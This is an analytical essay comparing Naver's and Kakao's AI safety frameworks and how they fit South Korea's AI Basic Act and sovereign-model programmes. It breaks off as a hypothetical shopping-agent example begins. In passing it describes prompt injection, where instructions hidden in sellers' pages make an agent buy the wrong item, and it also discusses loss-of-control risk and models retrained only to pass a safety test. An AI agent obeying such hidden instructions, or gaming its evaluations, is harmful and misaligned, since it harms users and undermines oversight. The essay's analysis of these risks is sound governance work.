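# Kakao's and Naver's AI safety frameworks compared, and their place in South Korea's AI governance

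## The two companies and the Korean rules they answer to

Naver and Kakao are South Korea's two largest internet platform companies. Both build large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and use them in services that tens of millions of people use. In 2024 each company published a safety framework, a document in which an AI developer states what dangers it looks for in its own systems and what it will do if it finds them. Naver published its AI Safety Framework (ASF) in June 2024. It has since relabelled that version "Beta" (ASF Beta), and it released the successor, ASF 2.0, in July 2026. Kakao published its framework, the Kakao AI Safety Initiative (Kakao ASI), in October 2024.

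No Korean law required Kakao or Naver to write an AI safety framework in 2024. Naver had promised one at an international summit in Seoul that May, where Kakao made a looser promise. A general AI law has since been passed and took effect in January 2026. The government has also been funding Korean AI models through a contest that Naver entered and lost and Kakao did not get into.

### Two platforms and their earlier ethics rules

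Naver runs the country's best-known search portal and has added shopping, maps, payments, cloud computing and web comics. Its language models are called HyperCLOVA X. Naver adopted AI Ethics Principles in 2021. In 2022 it set up the Consultation on Human-Centered AI's Ethical Considerations (CHEC), an internal process in which teams building a service consult on the ethical problems it may raise. Naver presented ASF Beta as a more detailed step after the principles and CHEC. CHEC is still in use, and its consultations have covered safety as well as ethics since version 2.0 of the framework.

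Kakao owns KakaoTalk, the messenger that most South Koreans use daily, and has built payments, banking and taxi-hailing around it. Its own language models are called Kanana. Kakao began its ethics work before Naver, with a charter on algorithms in January 2018. According to Kakao (2024), the company added clauses to the charter in 2019, in 2020 (on children and young people) and in 2022 (on privacy). In July 2022 it created a committee to oversee technology ethics across its subsidiaries, and in March 2023 that committee revised the charter into the KakaoGroup's Guidelines for Responsible AI, which contain ten principles. In 2024 Kakao added a clause, written with the Korean Society of AI Ethics, that warns against excessive dependence on AI and commits the company to preventing uses that threaten people's physical, mental or social safety. Nearly all of these provisions concern the people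 who use Kakao's services.

### The promises made in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments held the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day they announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about the most capable models. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has a copy of the text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

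A signatory assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It then sets thresholds, meaning levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company had adequately reduced it. The company may define a threshold by the model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company has to explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

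Next, the company describes how it will keep risk below the thresholds, such as by changing the model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. It also states in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. The company may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, it promises not to develop or deploy the model.

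For biological weapons, for example, a company might set its threshold at the point where a model gives an untrained person real help in producing a pathogen. If tests show that a new model reaches that threshold, the company adds filters and tests again. If the filtered model still gives that help, the company does not release it.

Signatories also promised to publish all this in a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They committed to assigning roles and resources for carrying out the framework and to explaining how, if at all, governments, academics and other outsiders help check it.

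The commitments have two weaknesses. First, each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, with no penalty for getting it wrong. Second, the commitments cover only "frontier AI", which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Read strictly, that definition may well exclude everything Naver has built. Naver still signed, and published ASF Beta less than four weeks after the summit.

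The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Naver and Samsung Electronics as the Korean signatories. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, but Kakao is not on the list. Kakao joined a separate document of 22 May, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). Fourteen companies initially joined the pledge, six of them Korean: Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom.

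The pledge is broader and much less demanding. Its signatories commit to internal governance and risk management policies under which they look for vulnerabilities, feed the results of their own evaluations back into the model's life cycle, consider outside evaluations "where appropriate", and monitor and respond to safety incidents. They also pledge to work on methods such as watermarking so that people can recognise AI-generated content. Much of the rest concerns economic and social benefits: investment in AI, help for startups, training for young people, and services for vulnerable groups.

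The pledge does not commit companies to set a threshold, hold back a model or publish a framework. The signatories "recognize" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promise to work in line with them, along with a UN resolution and the Hiroshima code of conduct. That sentence covers only responsible AI development in general, so it binds Kakao only weakly, if at all, to the stricter Commitments. Judging by the text of the two documents, Kakao had not committed to publish a safety framework on severe risks, and Kakao ASI goes beyond what the company had signed.

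### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 (Ministry of Science and ICT, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막*, 2024). The President signed the enforcement decree, which supplies the details, on 21 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, 2026), and both the Act and the decree took effect the next day. The law is as much an industrial policy as a safety statute. In the ministry's table of contents (2026), the chapter on technology and industry covers Articles 13 to 26, while the duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36.

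Those duties fall on businesses that provide AI. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by a Seoul law firm, distinguishes developers, who build and provide AI, from deployers, who offer products or services built on someone else's AI. One company can be both. People who only use the product have no duties.

The widest duty is transparency, set out in Article 31. A company must tell people in advance that a product runs on generative AI or high-impact AI, and it must label what generative AI produces. A machine-readable watermark is enough for ordinary output, but a deepfake needs a label that people can clearly recognise. Companies are exempt from some or all of these requirements where the use of AI is obvious or where they use the system only for internal business.

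High-impact AI means AI in listed areas, such as recruitment and loan screening, where it can seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights. Before offering an AI product, a company has to review whether it falls into this category, and it can ask the science minister to settle the matter. If the answer is yes, the company must:

- run a risk management plan;
- prepare a plan for explaining the AI;
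- protect users;
- put people in charge of supervising the system;
- keep records of these measures for five years.

It must also post the main points on its premises or website, with the supervisors' names and contact details, but it may leave out trade secrets. The law encourages but does not require an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights, and state bodies are to favour products that have had one.

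Article 32 comes closest to the concerns of the Seoul summit. It covers models trained with a total of at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). According to Shin & Kim's summary of the decree, the model must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a wide and significant effect on fundamental rights. The provider of such a model has to identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life cycle, set up a risk management system, and submit the results to the science minister. Shin & Kim mention no level of danger at which the provider must hold a model back, and in that respect the voluntary text of 2024 goes further than the binding one.

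By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it reads. A company training a model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need about 170 trillion tokens of text to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The penalties are small. A company that fails to give advance notice faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,000). Kakao, which reported revenue of 2.1 trillion won for the second quarter of 2026, takes in that much roughly every two minutes. For missing labels or neglected high-impact duties, the ministry starts with a corrective order. It has also announced a grace period of at least one year, until late January 2027 at the earliest, in which it will investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Meanwhile,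 it has published guidelines and runs a help desk.

Parliament has already amended the Act. Some changes applied from 22 January 2026, and the rest were due on 21 July, together with a revised decree. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes five parts of the draft decree, which deal with groups that have poor access to AI, preference for AI products in public purchasing, subsidies for users, venture funding and research institutes. None of these parts affects the duties in Articles 31 to 35.

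The duties that apply to Naver and Kakao have to be inferred from what the two companies do. Both are developers, Naver through HyperCLOVA X and Kakao through Kanana, and Kakao is also a deployer wherever it builds another company's model into its services. Both offer generative AI to the public, so the notice and labelling duties apply to both. The high-impact duties depend on the service. They do not apply to a chatbot that suggests restaurants, but both groups have financial affiliates, and the duties would apply to an affiliate that used AI to screen loan applicants. The safety duty in Article 32 probably applies to neither company today, because its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is so high. If so, the duties closest in subject to the two safety frameworks do not bind either company, and how Naver and Kakao handle severe risks is left to their own rules.

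The Korea AI Safety Institute, the state's technical body for AI safety, opened in November 2024. According to its *AI Safety Assessment*, its concerns include models that could help with chemical or biological weapons and models that could escape human oversight. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said in an interview for Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director* that the institute would work with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao to build a system for managing AI risks, and would keep the results of its safety evaluations confidential.

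### The state's contest for a sovereign model

Sovereign AI means models and infrastructure that a country or its firms build and control themselves. In June 2025 the government launched the national AI foundation model project, a contest to create such models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on. The goal was for the models to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The ministry lends the contestants computing power, supports them with data, and eliminates teams at each round.

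It picked five teams in 2025, led by Naver Cloud (Naver's cloud subsidiary), NC AI, SK Telecom, Upstage and LG AI Research. Kakao also applied but failed at the presentation stage, as did the telecoms company KT, according to *모두의 AI, 통신·AI·클라우드·플랫폼 참전한다…탐색전 치열* (박, 2026). Nam lists Kakao beside Naver among the developers that the contest eliminated, but this is only loosely true, because Kakao was never one of the five.

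The first evaluation ended on 15 January 2026. The ministry dropped two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, though observers had expected it to drop only one. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and user feedback for 25, but Naver Cloud was dropped over a separate originality requirement, as Asia Economy's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) explains. A model that handles video and sound needs encoders, which turn clips and recordings into numbers the model can process. Naver Cloud had used open-source encoders with their existing weights.

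Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that the licences were in order but that the contest required teams to design and train their models from scratch. A team could start from open-source code only if it wiped the weights and retrained the component on its own data. Naver answered that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was minor. The government did not consider that explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. The dispute was about where the parts came from and has no bearing on how safe Naver's models are.

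The startup Motif Technologies took the vacant place but lost it in the second evaluation on 18 August 2026. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that Motif had scored 47 on an international index of model ability, the highest of the four Korean teams, while the leading American models scored between 61 and 63. Motif's score was about three quarters of theirs, far below 95 percent, and the ministry said it was considering a redesign. Safety was not one of the three scoring headings in either round, although the evaluators credited LG AI Research with clear attention to safe and trustworthy AI.

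LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are now in the third round. The ministry had planned to name two finalists by the end of 2026 but now expects to do so in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The government has also earmarked 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for a separate, larger frontier AI programme, to start in March 2027. It would spend 3.9 trillion won of that on 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and the rest on training data, and participating companies would have to match the state's investment with private money (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

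Ryu told reporters that he wants the new programme open to firms that were not in the contest (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). That would let both Naver and Kakao apply.

The new programme could also trigger Article 32. Under the original contest plan, each finalist gets 1,000 chips for all of 2027. If these are Nvidia B200s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, a year of non-stop training comes to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the Act's threshold. Ten thousand of the same chips would pass it in four to five months, and the Vera Rubin chips are faster. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the first Korean model to come under the Act's safety duty may be one that the state has helped pay for.

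### Building alone or with OpenAI

Naver has made sovereign AI its selling point at home and abroad. When it announced ASF Beta, its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, called HyperCLOVA X a sovereign AI and argued that local culture and geopolitics affect a model's safety as well as its performance. Naver plans to build models with governments and companies in other countries and to identify the risks specific to each culture. The encoder dispute shows that the ministry took sovereignty to mean that every part of the model was trained in South Korea, while Naver's case rests more on who controls the model and whose culture it reflects.

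Kakao, by contrast, announced a partnership with OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, in February 2025 to use OpenAI's models in its services alongside its own Kanana models. ChatGPT became available inside KakaoTalk later that year. Kakao still seeks a role in state programmes, and in August 2026 it applied to run "AI for All", a free public chatbot. Naver Cloud, which many had expected to apply, did not, according to *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참* (서, 2026). The scheme's rules limit foreign models to 20 percent of the mix, so Kakao could not have relied on OpenAI for most of it.

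The choice of partner matters for safety rules because it determines which safety decisions each company can make. Naver trains HyperCLOVA X, so it can test the model during training or decline to release it. Kakao has the same power over Kanana. It has much less power over a model from OpenAI, because OpenAI decides how to train the model and when to release it. Kakao can decide only whether to offer the model to KakaoTalk's users and what filters to put around it.

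## What each framework counts as a risk

The three documents sort risks by different principles. Naver's ASF Beta sorted them by how a catastrophe could come about, Kakao ASI sorts them by whether the AI or a person is the source, and Naver's ASF 2.0 sorts them by who suffers and what they lose. The choice of principle matters most for the risk of people losing control over AI, which was one of only two risks in ASF Beta. Kakao ASI has a class for a similar risk, but ASF 2.0 does not mention loss of control.

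### ASF Beta: loss of control and misuse

When Naver announced ASF Beta in June 2024, it named two risks, misuse and "severe disempowerment of the human species," which it explained as a loss of human influence over an AI system. Asia Economy's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* (2024) described the framework as the first of its kind in South Korea.

Naver (2024) gave fuller definitions that August in *NAVER's AI Safety Framework (ASF)*, a post on the website of its AI brand CLOVA. It describes loss-of-control risk as the worry that AI could escape human control as it advances, which goes far beyond the effects of today's automation. A chatbot that replaced call-centre staff would therefore not count, however many jobs it eliminated.

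The Korean version expresses less concern about loss of control. In the copy now on its website, Naver (2024) writes that this risk does not rise steadily as AI improves, that some people think it could appear in very advanced systems, and that the company should keep checking because society is concerned. This may not be the original wording, because someone has edited the file since 2024. The copy names Naver's AI Safety Center as the document's manager, and Naver created the centre only in March 2026.

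In its August post, Naver defines misuse risk as using AI to develop dangerous biochemical weapons "or otherwise use them against their original purpose". The second half of that definition is broad enough to include a teenager who gets a homework helper to write insults. Elsewhere in the post, Naver describes misuse as deliberate manipulation "to catastrophic effect", which would exclude the teenager, and it does not specify how harmful a use must be to count.

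Naver gives a biochemical example of misuse risk. A program that helps chemists develop new substances could also help someone make a poison. Naver's answer in June 2024 was to open such a system only to users with specific qualifications. According to the Korean copy, misuse risk does not depend on how advanced a system is, so a small, old model can pose it too.

These two classes do not cover every risk that Naver recognized. *NAVER's approach to AI safety* (Naver, 2024), posted twelve days after the definitions, lists three types of risk and puts technological limitations first, as the most immediate. These limitations are hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), sensitive or biased training data, hate speech and unauthorized use of copyrighted material. ASF Beta mentions such limitations in a single sentence but has no class for them, probably because the Seoul commitments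 concern severe risks.

The same post describes the other two risks, misuse and loss of control, in more ordinary terms. Its examples of misuse are disinformation and scams. It attributes loss of control partly to people giving a highly intelligent AI too much power or leaving decisions to it altogether.

### Kakao ASI: the AI as source, or a person

The framework Kakao presented at its developer conference in October 2024 covered risks from both AI and people, including those that arise from negligence or mistakes, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI* (2024). In its own guide, *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework*, Kakao classifies a risk as technical if the AI generates it and ethical if a human does. Kakao expects this distinction to help it set priorities and prepare responses quickly.

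Kakao's environmental, social and governance report for 2024 gives the fullest account. It divides each of its two categories of risk into short-term and long-term risks (Kakao, 2025). Technical risks are those inherent in the AI system. In the short term, they are "model limitations", meaning incomplete or inaccurate results. In the long term, the system may behave unpredictably as it becomes more advanced.

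Kakao defines ethical risks as those that arise when people violate ethical principles while developing, deploying or using AI, in ways that may infringe human rights and dignity. It separates malicious use, which is intentional, from negligence, which covers carelessness and poor management of a system without intent to harm. Because the definition includes development, Kakao's own staff can cause these risks. Negligence would include an engineer forgetting to remove phone numbers from training data, or a user following a chatbot's advice on medicines without checking it.

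The long-term technical class is harder to interpret because its headings don't match its definition. The English heading is "Model Autonomy" and the Korean one is 통제 불가능, "uncontrollable", but the definition under both mentions only unpredictable behaviour. Unpredictable systems aren't necessarily hard to control. A chatbot may give surprising answers and still be easy to switch off, while an AI agent, which carries out tasks instead of just answering, might pursue an unwanted goal quite predictably and be hard to stop. The Korean heading suggests a class close to Naver's loss-of-control risk, but the definition describes a broader and much milder one. Kakao gives no example that would show which it means.

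Discrimination is also hard to classify in this scheme. Kakao's guide cites bias that a model learns from its training data as an important concern. A biased answer is a technical risk because it is faulty output, but it could equally count as negligence because somebody chose the data. The classification matters if it affects the remedy, since retraining a model differs from changing how a team selects its data.

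Kakao does not seem to have changed its risk classes since. It published its 2025 sustainability report on 24 June 2026. *Kakao Publishes Sustainability Report* (Lee, 2026), a news summary of the report, mentions the company's guardrail model, Kanana Safeguard, but no new way of sorting risks. This is only weak evidence, because a news summary could easily miss a small revision.

However, Kakao has shifted its attention towards agents. Its AI safety lead, Kim Kyung-hoon, told the developer conference in October 2026 that the company was building a system to detect, assess and respond to AI risks in the age of agents, and would soon add technical detection measures to its services, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도*. Unpredictable agent behaviour would fall into the class of risks that Kakao had labelled "long-term" two years earlier.

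### ASF 2.0: who suffers and what they lose

In ASF 2.0, Naver (2026) no longer sorts risks by cause. It names three groups to protect (users, members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem") and three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). Pairing each group with each value gives a grid of nine cells.

Naver gives no examples for the cells, but some are easy to fill. A shopping agent that orders the wrong product harms a user's economic value. If an AI summary wrongly lists a restaurant as closed, the owner loses money without having used the service, so the harm is to a member of society. Economic harm counts whether the service or an outside factor causes it, so fraud by a third party is included.

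Other cells are hard to interpret. Naver does not define the AI service ecosystem, which presumably includes the sellers, creators and developers who depend on its platform. It is unclear what a threat to the ecosystem's "life and physical safety" would be, and Naver's explanation of that value mentions only users and the public. Naver may have included that cell mainly to complete the three-by-three grid.

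Naver uses the grid as a starting point and also looks for risks that emerge while a team plans, develops and runs a service. It has since divided risks much more finely, into 110, according to 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026).

| | ASF Beta (2024) | Kakao ASI (2024) | ASF 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting principle | How a catastrophe could happen | Whether AI or a person is the source | Who suffers and what they lose |
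| Classes | Two | Four | Nine |
| Loss of control | Own class | Own class, defined as unpredictable behaviour | Not mentioned |
| Deliberate misuse | Own class | Own class | Spread across the cells |
| Faulty output | Mentioned, no class | Own class | Spread across the cells |
| Careless use | No class | Own class | Spread across the cells |

Sorting by harm closes the gap that Naver left in 2024. A hallucination now counts as a risk if it could cause injury or financial loss, whether or not anyone misused the system. But some harms fit none of the three values. If an assistant reveals a private conversation, the victim may suffer no injury, financial loss or discrimination. False claims about an election may also cause none of these, though Naver devoted a passage of its August 2024 post to that problem. Naver may well catch such cases through other rules, and its safety evaluations test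 for harmful or inaccurate output in general, but the grid has no obvious place for them. Kakao's wording about rights and dignity covers privacy more easily.

### Why Naver turned from models to services

Naver gives three reasons for the revision. The first is its "On-Service AI" strategy of building AI into existing services such as search and shopping. The second is that generative AI services, which typically sent every request to one large language model when Naver wrote ASF Beta, may now combine large and small models, some from outside the company. The third is the change in policy and regulation, especially the AI Basic Act.

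Song Dae-seop, Naver's AI safety policy leader, presented the framework at a forum in Seoul on 8 July 2026. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports Song's argument that making a single model safe was no longer enough, because the task had grown to designing and running services that combine various models and reach tens of millions of people. Naver therefore replaced a single standard centred on performance with one that also considers context, use and impact.

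Naver makes a good case, reported by 이데일리, that one model carries different risks in search, shopping and weather. Suppose a model gets one fact in a hundred wrong. An error would usually mean getting rained on if it were in a weather summary, or a wasted payment if a shopping agent made it, but in an answer about drug doses it could cause a death. Testing the model alone gives the same error rate for all three uses and doesn't measure how much harm the errors would do in each.

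Combining models creates further problems that no test of a single model will reveal. Suppose a small model reads sellers' pages and sends the text to a larger one that can place orders. Both might pass their own safety tests, yet an instruction hidden in a seller's page could get through the first model and make the second buy something. When one of the models comes from another company, the finished service is the part Naver can best examine, as it is for Kakao with OpenAI's models.

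The AI Basic Act only partly supports the change. Its rules on high-impact AI suit a framework built around services, but its safety duty for very large models concerns the models themselves.

### The missing class

Naver writes in ASF 2.0 that it has refined the misuse risks of ASF Beta into risks that may arise within services. It gives no similar explanation for loss of control, and the terms "loss of control", "disempowerment" and "biochemical weapons" do not appear in the text. Lee's report of Song's talk gives no reason for the omission.

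Naver may have stopped working on loss of control because the danger is remote, and turned to more likely harms. ASF Beta's definition already excluded present-day automation, and HyperCLOVA X is not among the world's most capable models, so checks for loss of control may have had nothing to detect. Most harm to Naver's users will come from wrong answers, scams and unfair treatment.

However, some dangers come from the model rather than the service. If HyperCLOVA X could help an untrained person produce a pathogen, it would have that ability in every service that used it, even if users could draw it out only in some. The resulting deaths would fit the cell for members of society and physical safety. But that cell also covers a pedestrian injured because of a navigation error, and a team filling it in for a map or weather service has little reason to think about pathogens.

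Loss of control fits the grid even less well, because disempowerment is not in itself an injury, a financial loss or a form of discrimination. People could lose the ability to steer a system before it had hurt anyone, which is when a company would most want to notice. A company using a grid that starts from harm to a protected group is likely to notice the problem late.

People can also use a Naver model outside Naver's services. In August 2024 Naver linked loss of control to open-source release, which makes it hard to monitor what people do with a model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can build services that the developer never reviews.

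Korean press coverage has mostly presented ASF 2.0 as an expansion. *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개* (박, 2026) describes it as extending the concept of safety to user protection. *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (정, 2026) reports that it covers the performance and risk level of models as well as the protection of users and services. *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* (유, 2026), published in October, describes Kakao and Naver as part of a worldwide move from checking models to managing the risks of services and agents.

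That reading may be right about Naver's practice. The AI Safety Center's remit covers everything from the model to the service, and Naver still hosts ASF Beta under the centre's name, so its checks for loss of control may continue. But Naver does not say so in ASF 2.0, and outsiders can hold a company only to what it has published. Naver's classification now covers more everyday harm and less extreme risk.

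Agents may reopen the question of how to classify loss of control. Naver ends ASF 2.0 by describing services that reason and act on their own within the scope users delegate to them, and it promises to examine risks that need a new definition. An agent that exceeded its scope would be a small case of lost control. Kakao already has a class that could cover such a case, although it defines that class in a single line.

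## What triggers a test, what stops a release, and who decides

Of the three documents, only ASF Beta has a timetable for testing, and only Kakao ASI names a test result that blocks a release. ASF 2.0 instead ties safety work to the launch of each service and makes it clearer who is responsible.

### ASF Beta: every three months, or after a sixfold jump

Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024), the text of ASF Beta, divides AI into three technological levels to handle loss-of-control risk. Frontier AI has the highest capabilities that exist now or will exist within a few years. Naver aims to evaluate these systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. Future AI will get an evaluation schedule once its capabilities are clearer. Hyperscale AI, the lowest level, has no evaluation cycle.

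Naver does not say which level HyperCLOVA X belongs to. The rule makes most sense if the model counts as frontier AI, but elsewhere in the document Naver calls its Korean language model "hyperscale", which would exempt it from the timetable. Naver probably did not intend that exemption, because it also writes that large language models in general should undergo periodic reviews.

A sixfold rise in performance is hard to measure, since a model that answers 40 percent of test questions correctly cannot score six times higher. Naver therefore suggests training compute as an indicator, because larger systems usually perform better.

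By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training a hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens would take 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³ operations. Naver would reach six times that, 5.4 × 10²⁴, by doubling the parameters and tripling the training tokens. The new model would need a test even if the last test had been a week earlier.

Yet 5.4 × 10²⁴ is only about 5 percent of the 10²⁶ operations at which the AI Basic Act's safety duty begins. A second sixfold increase would bring the total to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and a third, to 1.9 × 10²⁶, would cross the Act's threshold. On this measure, Naver's voluntary rule applies much earlier than the law.

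However, a trigger based on training compute misses some changes. If Naver gives an existing model web access or lets it make payments, the model can do more harm even though its training compute has hardly changed. The quarterly test would catch the change, but people might have been using the new version for almost three months by then.

The bigger problem is that the rule sets when Naver should test but not what result would be unacceptable. Naver says it tests to see whether loss-of-control risk rises as systems advance, but it does not explain how it would measure that risk or what it would do if it found an increase. Naver could get alarming results every quarter and still release the model without breaking the rule.

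For misuse risk, Naver does link its assessment to a decision. It asks whether a system has a general or a special purpose and how much it needs safeguards:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until further safeguards are in place |
| **Special purpose** | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

The chemistry program that Naver would open only to qualified users is a special-purpose system. Naver has to block that kind of ability in general-purpose systems, such as chatbots.

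"Do not deploy" is the strictest rule in any of the three documents, but Naver weakens it by adding that such cases may arise "in theory". In its softer June 2024 announcement, Naver said it would withhold any system needing extensive safeguards, whatever its purpose, until it had reduced the risk. Naver would therefore only delay a dangerous special-purpose system under the announcement, while the matrix would require it not to deploy the system at all.

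Naver also doesn't define a "low" or "high" need for safeguards. It asks teams to calculate the probability of risks over a system's life, but doesn't say what probability would move a system from one level to the other.

### ASF 2.0: a check for each service

Under Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), planning a service starts a consultation process called CHEC 2.0, in which the service team works with Naver's AI Safety Center until after launch. Through CHEC 2.0, Naver also tracks how it uses AI across all its services.

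A new matrix determines how much safety work a service needs. A service falls in the special domain if it belongs to an area where the AI Basic Act recognises high-impact AI, and in the general domain otherwise. Naver then considers the likely impact on the groups and values it wants to protect and, for general services, whether the scope of use is broad or narrow. The outcomes are:

- **Special domain, high impact:** Naver carries out an impact assessment before launch and continues safety evaluations afterwards.
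- **Special domain, low impact:** the team sets up safety measures suited to the service in advance.
- **General domain, broad scope or high expected impact:** the team also sets up measures in advance, considering the many purposes for which people may use the service.
- **General domain, narrow scope and low impact:** the team sets up measures suited to the service, then deals with problems after launch.

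Naver's explanation has no separate rule for a general service that is widely used but has little impact, such as a weather summary. Naver seems to treat broad use as a sign of high impact, reasoning that a service's impact can change as it spreads.

Naver has changed the meaning of "special" since ASF Beta and now ties it to the law. This prevents Naver from quietly narrowing the category to suit a product. But a tool for designing molecules, which ASF Beta would probably have treated as special, now qualifies only if the law covers that use.

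The most serious outcome in the new matrix is an assessment, whereas in ASF Beta it was a refusal. Naver says it uses safety evaluations to determine whether a service meets its standards, so a service can presumably fail. But it doesn't publish the standards or say what happens to a service that fails.

ASF 2.0 does not include the quarterly cycle, the sixfold trigger or the "do not deploy" cell, and Naver does not say whether they still apply. If they do, its frontier models are still due for a test every three months. Otherwise, a new version of HyperCLOVA X installed in an existing service would come under the "ongoing" evaluations that Naver promises after launch without saying how often it will run them.

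### Kakao ASI: no release at "high"

Kakao evaluates risks with safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and automated red-teaming, and grades them low, medium or high. If the risk is high, it retrains the model or adds controls, then tests again, and it releases the model only when the risk is medium or low. Kakao repeats this cycle of identifying, assessing and responding to risks from design through updates, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI*. It has no fixed interval like Naver's three months.

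How strict this rule is depends on the criteria for the grades, which Kakao's ESG report does not give. If "high" meant that a model could help an untrained person make a pathogen, Kakao could release almost anything less dangerous, but many models might fail their first test if "high" meant giving one harmful answer in a thousand.

A team that retrains a model until it passes the retest may teach it only to pass that test. Holding back some questions for the final round would reduce this risk, but Kakao does not say whether it does so. It also does not set a point at which it would give up on a model.

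Services go through a separate review. A department that builds an AI service must apply to the AI Safety team before using or launching it. The team consults specialists in privacy, law, security, external affairs and public relations, then sends back its opinion and the results of its safety evaluation. The department makes changes in response, and the two repeat the exchange if necessary.

For an internal tool, such as one that summarises meetings, the review ends there. A public service also needs a completed "key checklist for safe AI" and approval from the ERM Committee, Kakao's company-wide risk committee. The checklist covers planning, data, model development and operation, with questions about social ethics and service quality at each stage.

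A lighter process for internal tools is reasonable when only a few employees use them and can spot mistakes. It is less reasonable for an internal agent with access to customer records or KakaoTalk's code, because the agent could do more harm than many public chatbots.

### Who has the final say

ASF Beta assigned the first discussion of risks to Naver's Future AI Center, which brought different teams together. A risk management working group chose which issues to raise with the board, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision.

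Naver now describes three layers. Service teams apply the framework. The middle layer includes the risk management working group and the AI Safety Center, which was created in March 2026 under the chief corporate responsibility officer. The center guides and trains service teams and manages safety across the company. The board still makes the final decisions, but Naver does not say which cases must reach it, so a service could probably launch without the board discussing it.

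At Kakao, the AI Safety team evaluates the model and passes the results to the ERM Committee, which reviews them and determines what needs a decision from management. The chief executive gives final approval for the model's release. Kakao's board has no role in this process, though its ESG committee had a training session on the AI risk management system in December 2024.

Naver's decision process is further removed from commercial pressure. Kakao's chief executive is responsible for revenue and launch dates as well as safety, which gives them strong reasons to approve a product. A board with outside directors is better placed to refuse, but only if someone refers the case to it. An advantage of Kakao's process is that a named person has to approve each model. Neither company gives its safety team a stated right to block a release. Naver writes that its AI Safety Center remains independent,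 but the centre is still part of an executive's organisation.

On 30 July 2026, Kakao announced a panel of seven outside experts to advise its AI & Technology Ethics Subcommittee (Lee, 2026, *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics*). The experts include specialists in software, philosophy and ethics, the head of a UNICEF centre, and Kim Myung-joo, director of the state's AI Safety Institute. The panel will meet regularly, and Kakao says it will reflect the recommendations in its internal policies and make the panel's activities public.

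The panel gives Kakao independent advice on policy, but it doesn't provide independent oversight. Kakao doesn't describe the panel as having a vote on particular releases or a right to see test results.

Kim's membership also creates a possible conflict of interest. When his institute opened in 2024, Kakao signed an agreement with it on building a safety framework. If the institute later evaluated a Kanana model, Kim, its director, would be judging a company whose policies he had helped to shape. He might still be impartial, and his knowledge of the company could improve the evaluation. But outsiders would find his impartiality harder to check, especially as the institute keeps its evaluation results confidential.

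Naver promises to consult independent experts in safety evaluations and "key decision-making processes". As written, this involves outsiders more closely in decisions than Kakao's panel does, but Naver does not name the experts or say when it has to consult them.

### A shopping agent in all three procedures

A hypothetical shopping agent compares products, chooses one and pays from the user's account. In a trial, instructions hidden on sellers' pages make it buy the wrong item in one of every 500 purchases. At that rate, a million purchases a month would include 2,000 wrong orders.

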